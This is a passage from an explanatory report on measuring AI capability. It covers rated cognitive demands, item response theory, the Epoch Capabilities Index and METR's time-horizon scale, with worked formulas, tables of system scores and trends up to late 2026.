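Demand ratings can explain why a model seems able to reason on one benchmark but not on another. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, but scores 62% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13% on the hard half. The ratings suggest that it reasons well up to about level 3 and often fails at level 4.

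The mislabelling sometimes comes from people other than a benchmark's designers. GPQA's designers wanted questions that people could not answer with a web search, but others began to treat the scores as a measure of reasoning. GPQA's Diamond subset is harder than the full set but has slightly lower reasoning demands, because the added difficulty comes mostly from specialist knowledge.

A more debatable case is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses when puzzles get large enough. One puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs. Zhou and colleagues reply that extra discs mainly add volume, so the collapse is not evidence of a limit on reasoning. That follows from their definitions, but an evaluator of autonomous AI may care about the collapse anyway, because long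 jobs often require hundreds of dependent steps and a mistake in one of them may cause the whole job to fail.

### The case for rated demands

Supporters mainly argue that the levels do not depend on which AI systems exist. If evaluators estimate difficulty from the passes and failures of this year's systems, the estimates may shift when next year's systems join the data. A rubric stays the same, and so does an old system's ability profile, because the evaluator calculates it from that system's results alone. The scales also have room for higher levels as AI improves. However, the levels still depend on human ability, because the rule of thumb behind them refers to how many people could answer a question.

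A profile can also help explain a failure in a way that a single difficulty score cannot. GPT-4o rated one medical question at level 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 2 for quantitative reasoning. If a system with an ability of 4 in both kinds of reasoning but only 3 in applied sciences fails this question, its developer should suspect a lack of medical knowledge before poor arithmetic.

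Finally, evaluators can rate a task before any person or AI system has attempted it. Hierarchical complexity has the same advantage, but a language model can rate cognitive demands in minutes. The ratings also help predict whether a system will correctly answer questions it has not seen.

### Tasks that are not questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written questions with short answers. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that required long texts or had several valid answers, because AI graders could not mark them reliably. They acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or adapting to events, and that the rubrics do not cover navigation, images or robotics.

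The gaps matter for autonomous work. Recolouring a chart with the mouse would get low ratings on nearly every scale because it needs little knowledge or reasoning, but such tasks have been hard for AI systems, partly because the systems perceive images poorly. The taxonomy behind the rubrics had a category for visual processing, but Zhou and colleagues dropped it because they were testing only text. Restoring it would be a natural extension.

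Tracing a fault between two programs is hard to rate because the instruction may be one sentence long, and the demands depend on where the fault turns out to be. A rater who sees only the instruction has to guess, but if raters need to see the solution, they can't rate tasks that nobody has done. None of the 18 scales directly covers noticing that an approach has failed, undoing the damage and trying something else. The critical thinking scale comes closest because it includes monitoring one's own thought processes. The volume scale reflects how long the job takes a person, but not what makes it long.

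Zhou and colleagues expect future versions to cover AI agents, and they encourage others to add scales, including for propensities (what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a study of propensities, already uses the existing demand ratings to estimate the risk of a failure before a system answers.

### How demands combine

A system's chance of success depends on how a task's demands combine, so even a complete profile would not determine it. In some tasks, one ability can make up for another. For example, a person who cannot see a friend's face clearly may recognise the voice. In other tasks, every ability is essential. Excellent legal knowledge does not help a translator who cannot read the contract's language.

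Zhou and colleagues tested several simple rules for combining the scales. Suppose a task has two demands, and a system's ability is two levels above the first and two below the second. The logistic curve gives success rates of 88% on the first demand and 12% on the second. The ordinary average, which lets strengths fully make up for weaknesses, gives the system a 50% chance of completing the task. The minimum, which lets the weakest ability decide the result, gives 12%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two rates' product, gives 32%. The rule that best separated passes from failures was between the ordinary average and the geometric mean, so weaknesses counted for more than strengths but did not decide the result alone.

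No such rule is likely to suit every task. When Zhou and colleagues trained statistical models to predict passes and failures from the ratings, a model that could learn interactions between demands did better than one that only gave each demand a fixed weight. But an evaluator cannot work out those interactions from the two profiles, and the model had to learn them from thousands of each system's past results.

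## Scales calibrated from AI results with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates task difficulty from AI systems' past results alone, so nobody has to rate the tasks or time people doing them. An evaluator records the results in a table with one row for each system and one column for each task, then fits a statistical model to find the abilities and difficulties that best explain the passes and failures. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because benchmarks saturate within a few years and few systems have attempted all of them.

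### One parameter or two

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which is the logistic curve from the first section. It gives each task only one number, its difficulty, so every task has the same curve, shifted left or right.

Real tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model therefore gives each task a second number, its discrimination (a), which sets the steepness of the curve:

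P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

With a discrimination of 1, this is the Rasch model. For a system with an ability of 1, discrimination changes the chances as follows:

| Discrimination | Chance at difficulty 0 | Chance at difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% |

A task with low discrimination may have ambiguous instructions, so strong systems sometimes fail it and weak ones sometimes pass it by luck. If discrimination is negative, stronger systems fail more often than weaker ones, and the answer key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel used IRT this way to find likely labelling errors, according to the review in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). Some versions of IRT add two more numbers per task, a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for tasks that even a perfect system would sometimes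 fail.

The choice of item response model affects how much each pass counts. When every system attempts every task, the Rasch model ranks the systems in the same order as their percentage scores, so it adds little to the ranking. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that the two rankings were identical on a set of online comments, and that ability and average score had a correlation of 0.99.

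Under the two-parameter model, each pass counts in proportion to the task's discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two systems that pass the same percentage of tasks can therefore receive different abilities. If one system passes only a task with a discrimination of 2, and another passes only a task with a discrimination of 0.5, the first gets the higher ability, even if the second system's task was harder.

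### Estimating ability and difficulty together

It may seem circular to estimate difficulties from abilities and abilities from difficulties. The Rasch model avoids the circle by comparing two tasks using only the systems that passed exactly one of them. For the function and the chart in the first section's table, the logistic curve gives:

chance of passing only the function / chance of passing only the chart = e^(chart's difficulty − function's difficulty)

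Ability has cancelled out, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong systems. Suppose 60 systems pass only the function and 3 pass only the chart. The ratio is 60 / 3 = 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the chart is about three units harder. This matches the difficulties of 2 and −1 in the table.

In the two-parameter model, ability cancels only if the two tasks discriminate equally. One way to fit the model is to start with rough guesses, adjust the task parameters to make the observed results as likely as possible, do the same for the abilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. But every added system brings another unknown ability, so the task estimates can stay biased however many systems take the test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids the procedure for this reason. A common alternative is to assume that abilities follow a bell curve and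 average over it, which works well if the assumption is roughly right.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is whenever abilities are estimated with the logistic curve, and in the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predicted chances of success unchanged. For example, an AI with ability 1 has a 12% chance of success on a task with difficulty 3 and discrimination 1, and the chance is still 12% after rescaling because 1 × (1 − 3) and 0.5 × (2 − 6) both equal −2. Evaluators therefore have to fix the zero and the unit by convention.

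### Linking different tests

Suppose one group of systems attempted only the function and the translation, and a newer group attempted only the translation and the fault. The older group's results show that the translation is one unit harder than the function, and the newer group's results show that the fault is three units harder than the translation. The fault must then be four units harder than the function, even though no system attempted both.

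The same chain lets the evaluator compare systems that took different tests. System A, from the older group, passes the function 73% of the time, so its ability is one unit above the function's difficulty. System C, from the newer group, passes the fault half the time, so its ability equals the fault's difficulty, which is four units above the function's. System C's ability is therefore three units above System A's.

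An error in the translation would shift every newer system and task relative to the older ones. This would happen if the newer systems had seen that contract in training, because it would look easier for them than it really is. Evaluators therefore prefer many overlapping tasks, or many systems that have taken both tests. Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch AI's index, with about 300 systems and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. The internal version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, because too few results connect the private data to the public data, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*.

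### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the two-parameter model from single tasks to whole benchmarks, using the framework that Ho and colleagues developed:

performance = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

Here C_m is the ability of system m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x). The result is the system's expected score on the benchmark rather than its chance of passing one task.

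The slope does the same job as discrimination, but it depends largely on how widely the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks are spread. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a system from failing most of them to passing most of them. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of grid puzzles:

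| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, developers' reports and independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. The formula lets them compare systems that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI now includes a system only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information about ability.

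Epoch AI fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It still uses both values, though it may revisit them. The table below gives some of Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| System | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
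| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best systems gained about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before then. The top three systems in the table are less than a point apart, a gap much narrower than their intervals, so their order could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI has adopted a Bayesian version of the index, which produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the reasons for the change were better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between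 systems.

A score of 150 is hard to interpret without the benchmark results it corresponds to. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) scored 7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 1% on FrontierMath, a harder mathematics benchmark, while GPT-5 (150) scored 87% and 25%. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lord's objection applies here too, because another curve could fit the same benchmark results with different spacing on the scale.

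### The case for learning difficulty from AI

IRT measures what evaluators want to know, which is how hard tasks are for AI systems. Evaluators who use the other scales have to assume that a proxy, such as structure, rated demands or human time, is a good guide to that difficulty. With IRT, if AI systems keep failing the chart task, its estimated difficulty rises, even if the evaluator doesn't know why they fail.

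The method also takes little computation once results exist. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used about 280 hours of GPU time to run around a hundred language models on two benchmarks, but fitting 159 IRT models to the results took less than one hour on an ordinary processor. The ECI can require even less computation because it reuses published scores, and Ho and colleagues' original version took only seconds to fit. A scale based on human time, by contrast, requires skilled people to spend hours or days on the longest tasks.

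Calibrated tasks can also make later tests cheaper. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each task based on the system's earlier results, avoiding tasks the system would almost certainly pass or fail. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The savings could be larger for autonomous tasks, which take much longer to run than single questions. But evaluators must first calibrate the tasks by running them on many systems, which is expensive when the tasks are long.

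### Few test-takers, many of them related

Researchers have calibrated short questions using results from thousands of language models, more than 5,000 in the case of Metabench. Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 systems for their IRT analysis of METR's software tasks.

Testing more systems gives a more precise estimate of a task's difficulty. For a rough calculation, suppose 20 unrelated systems each have a 50% chance of passing a task, and the evaluator already knows their abilities exactly. The 95% margin of error on the task's difficulty is then about ±0.9 units, nearly the gap between Systems A and B. With 500 such systems, it shrinks to about ±0.2. If the 20 systems are really ten pairs of near-copies, the margin grows to about ±1.2.

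In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard estimation tools work on AI data. Many of these tools were built for human exams, which usually have many more test-takers and far fewer questions than AI benchmarks. Human abilities also tend to follow a bell curve, whereas those of AI systems may cluster, for instance when several developers release similar systems or one company releases a family of them.

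Jiang and colleagues took realistic task difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then simulated tables of passes and failures under three IRT models. Since they had chosen the true values, they could check how well each tool recovered them. They compared four tools across 18,000 conditions:

- Marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities.
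- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values.
- Variational inference, a faster approximation to the same kind of answer.
- A neural network of the kind that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, proposed.

The classical tools could become too slow or demanding to use on large benchmarks. Those that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few systems or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in tests of autonomous AI. The simulated systems followed an IRT formula, which real systems may not, so the study tests the tools but not whether the formulas suit AI.

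Large datasets can also contain less evidence than they appear to. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* analyses 1,000 openly available language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Only 869 were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. When the researchers split the 1,000 models at random and estimated question difficulties separately from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. That shows the estimates are stable for this population, but both halves contained closely related models, so the difficulties could still be wrong for a system trained in a new way.

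The estimated distances between systems may change even when their ranking is stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used abilities estimated from benchmark results to track the price of AI at constant quality, and estimated that it fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for possible contamination barely changed the ranking of systems (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points. Using IRT to measure the speed of AI progress carries the same risk, because speed depends on the distances between systems.

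ECI scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results, even for systems that nobody has retested. In an earlier version of the index, OpenAI's o3 scored about 144.3 at its high reasoning setting. By September 2026, o3's score was 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5). The versions differ in how reasoning settings are handled, which may explain part of the change. Still, the difference equals more than two months of progress at the current rate, so a chart of past progress should use scores from a single version.

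### Can one number describe ability?

The formulas above give each system a single ability, which implies that the same tasks should be hard for every system. But a system trained to operate a visual screen might do well on the chart and badly on the translation, while a system trained on text might do the opposite. A single scale has to give the chart a difficulty somewhere between its difficulties for the two systems, which would be wrong for both.

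One number still predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But Claude systems tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. In a separate analysis of similar data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two factors explained most of the variation. The first resembled general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", reflected strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

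The ECI is therefore an average whose weights depend partly on which benchmarks exist. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though no system's performance had changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. A highly specialised system may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, which is a problem for an evaluator worried about one dangerous skill.

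Using results on individual tasks would remove the problem of splitting, but many benchmarks publish only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the results for each question, partly so that others can check whether it measures the intended ability.

Multidimensional IRT replaces each system's single ability with a separate ability for each underlying skill, and gives each task a weight for each skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors (strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and sensitivity to harm in context) explained most of the differences between language models on their safety benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analyzes benchmarks question by question to identify the abilities they actually test. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics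 index of 160 means that a system does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical system with a general ECI of 160, even if its own general ECI is lower.

Most multidimensional models add the weighted abilities together, so they have the same flaw as an ordinary average, in that strengths can fully make up for weaknesses. Extra abilities also add unknowns to estimate, which makes the shortage of test-takers worse. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) limits the complexity by assuming that each question depends only on the ability for its benchmark domain. Its model also allows for skewed and clustered abilities, which addresses part of the problem Jiang and colleagues found.

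### Tasks that no system has solved

Hernández-Orallo's objection to scales based on a population of solvers applies fully to IRT. If every system fails a task, a higher difficulty always makes those failures more likely, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. Passes and failures alone therefore cannot distinguish between two tasks that all of today's systems fail, even if next year's systems will pass one and the other will remain out of reach for decades.

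Statisticians can keep the estimate finite by adding a prior, an assumption made before seeing any results about which difficulties are plausible. For an unsolved task, the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. Nearly unsolved benchmarks have a milder version of this problem because most of their scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where large differences in ability barely change the score. Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and they report much wider uncertainty for them. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds similar uncertainty estimates to the neural method that Jiang and colleagues tested, so evaluators can see which tasks have unreliable difficulty estimates.

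Results more detailed than pass or fail help when systems come close to succeeding. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combines passes and failures with the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer. A model can fail two questions even though it gave the correct answer a 30% probability on one and almost none on the other. Long autonomous tasks rarely have a single correct answer whose probability can be measured, but an evaluator can run the system many times instead. Under the Rasch model, 3 successes in 100 attempts put the task's difficulty about 3.5 units above the system's ability. No successes in 100 attempts would show only that the gap is probably at least that large.

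When no system has passed a task, evaluators can try to predict its difficulty from its content. They first use IRT to estimate the difficulty of tasks that some systems have passed. They then train a second statistical model to predict those difficulties from the tasks' descriptions, and apply it to new tasks. Truong and colleagues use this approach to avoid running many language models on every new question.

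The demand levels from the previous section could also serve as the inputs. Suppose that, among tasks systems have passed, difficulty rises by 0.8 units with each extra level of logical reasoning. An unsolved task rated one level above an otherwise similar solved task would then get a difficulty 0.8 units higher. This hybrid would keep IRT's main advantage, because the weights come from AI results, and could still place a task on the scale before any system has attempted it.

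The prediction may fail if unsolved tasks are hard for a reason that solved tasks do not share, such as having to recover from mistakes over several days of work. Evaluators can partly check for this by leaving the newest systems out of the data and predicting the difficulty of tasks that all the older systems failed. They can then use the newest systems' results to check whether the tasks predicted to be hardest were the hardest.

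## Scales based on how long people take

These scales rate a task by how long skilled people take to complete it, so they can place a task that every AI system fails, provided that a person can do it. Evaluators time people on a set of tasks, run AI systems on the same tasks, and measure how the systems' success rate falls as human time rises. A system's time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate drops to a chosen level, usually 50%. In 2023, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing AI in terms of human working time, and METR turned the idea into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

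### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each with a human time of eight hours. The other 66 were new software atomic actions (SWAA), which are single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. Without them, the scale could not measure systems from before 2023, such as GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds.

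Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

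The method needs a clear pass or fail on every task. For HCAST tasks with a graded score, a system passes if it reaches the same target people were aiming for. RE-Bench problems have no natural end point because a solver can keep improving the result, so Kwa and colleagues fixed the human time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

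### Timing people

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They know the field but have never seen the task or the code it involves, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer.

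The 2025 paper used more than 800 such attempts, or baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the short tasks, but only 286 of 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time. If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt, and it suits a logarithmic scale because its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the times. According to METR's note on the limits of its method, ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

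Some tasks have no reliable successful human attempt to time. For 21 tasks in the original suite, the researchers themselves estimated how long a human would take. METR now also uses estimates from outside experts and the times of staff who completed a task while checking its quality.

### From test runs to a horizon

Before testing a system, METR chooses its harness on a separate set of practice tasks. It then runs the system several times on each task in the main suite (eight times in the 2025 paper) and fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

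P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This resembles the two-parameter model of item response theory, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from timing people, and the steepness is set for each system instead of each task, so only h and β have to be fitted for each system.

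Taking the logarithm of human time means assuming that each doubling lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks that take between two and thirty minutes.

Suppose the fit for an imaginary system gives:

log-odds of success = 4.2 − 0.6 × log₂(minutes)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of passes per failure. At a success rate of 50%, there is one pass per failure, so the log-odds are 0. The log-odds are 0 when log₂(minutes) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes.

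At 80%, there are four passes per failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. That requires log₂(minutes) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6, or about 4.7, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. The same formula gives the success rate at any other length:

| Human time | log₂(minutes) | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
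| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

The imaginary system's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A single β sets the shape of the whole curve, so the two horizons are not independent measurements. If a system starts to pass a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the system is no worse at short tasks. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but thinks the task suite is too small to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

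For the same reason, horizons at very high success rates can't be measured reliably. The formula gives the imaginary system a 99% horizon of 38 seconds, but that number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

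Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine variants counts as much as three unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR randomly resamples the families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refits the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa reports having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

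Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, because systems tend to pass and fail the same tasks. An unusually hard selection of tasks would therefore lower all their horizons.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. AI systems are faster than people partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages, and because they need to look up less.

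A system with a two-hour horizon can reliably pass some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon on METR's original suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It reliably passed a third of the tasks near that length, reliably failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits how much a user can gain by trying again. If every attempt at every task were an independent coin toss, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. If only the mixed third of tasks behaved this way, five attempts would solve nearly all of that third and all of the reliable third, or about 66% of all tasks. The other third would still be unsolved after a hundred attempts.

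A two-hour horizon is also weak evidence of how a model would do on two-hour jobs in general. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other kinds of work can be far shorter. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. An employee doing two hours of work also draws on months of familiarity with a project, which METR's contractors lack.

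Even within software, a 50% success rate is too low for many purposes. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. The system might need help half as often, but each remaining failure would probably be more complex and take a person longer to fix.

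The meaning of a time horizon becomes unclear when it reaches months or years. People doing a three-year project normally work with colleagues and get feedback from a manager. The tasks behind METR's original series involved no interaction with people, so they cannot show whether a "three-year horizon" would include that help.

### From seconds in 2019 to a working week in 2026

In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues report that horizons grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

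In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. It also switched to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

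| System | Original suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of these changes are well within the original intervals, but the older systems moved down and the newer ones moved up, which makes progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The speed of progress on this scale therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

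METR corrected the series again in March 2026. The fit had used faulty regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameter values), and fixing it lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as systems approached the top of the suite's difficulty range.

By then, the best measured system was Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how badly the result fitted her forecast.

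METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new tasks, called TH2, include some that take people far longer than anything in the original suite and some that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The article puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

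| Version | Systems released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, revised | 2019 | 207 days |
| Original suite, with systems up to late 2025 | 2019 | 196 days |
| | 2023 | 165 days |
| | 2024 | 109 days |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | 2019 (using original values for the oldest systems) | 196 days |
| | 2023 | 131 days |
| | 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | Recent systems | About 110 days |

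Both news reports state that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for systems released since 2023.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time is four months or seven. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees often become useful after about a month. At the seven-month rate, they expected AI to reach it around mid-2029. If the horizon is now about 40 hours, reaching 167 takes about two more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would put the milestone in mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues allowed for this possibility if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

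### The case for human time

People already use hours to plan and pay for work. A manager can picture a task that takes an engineer a day, but not an Epoch Capabilities Index of 150. Kwa describes the horizon as a way to turn benchmark performance into an intuitive comparison with people.

The unit also stays the same across years, unlike percentage scores on successive benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, which is clearly harder than MMLU, though the scores can't be used to tell by how much. On a scale of human time, an eight-hour project is 9,600 times as long as a three-second question, whichever benchmarks they come from. This allowed METR to put GPT-2 and o3 on one chart even though hardly any tasks would give an informative score for both.

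Human times do not depend on AI results, so testing a new system cannot change a task's difficulty or an older system's horizon, whereas it can in item response theory. Old horizons do change when METR revises the tasks, as they did in TH1.1, but anyone can trace the changes to particular tasks and timings.

An evaluator could also use this method to measure a single AI system, since the fit takes task difficulty as given. Human times can distinguish between two tasks that every system fails, for example if one takes people ten hours and the other a hundred. This gives the evaluator a testable prediction that the hundred-hour task is also harder for AI, though it may not be.

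All of these advantages assume that the human times are roughly right.

### What errors in the times would do

The consequences of an error in the human times depend on whether it affects all tasks equally. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, so is every system's horizon. The doubling time is still correct, because the whole line on the chart moves up without changing its slope.

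An error in the task times changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with task length, and even then the long-run trend changes little. The increase from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes is 3,300-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. If the times were accurate for short tasks but twice too long for tasks of about two hours, the true number would be nearly 11 doublings, and the doubling time would lengthen by less than a tenth.

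Recent trends are much more sensitive to errors in the human times. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 121 to 320 minutes, only 1.4 doublings. If the human times were accurate for tasks of about two hours but twice as long as they should be for tasks of about five hours, most of that gain would disappear.

### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to make a small set of real changes to it. At those ratios, a change that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

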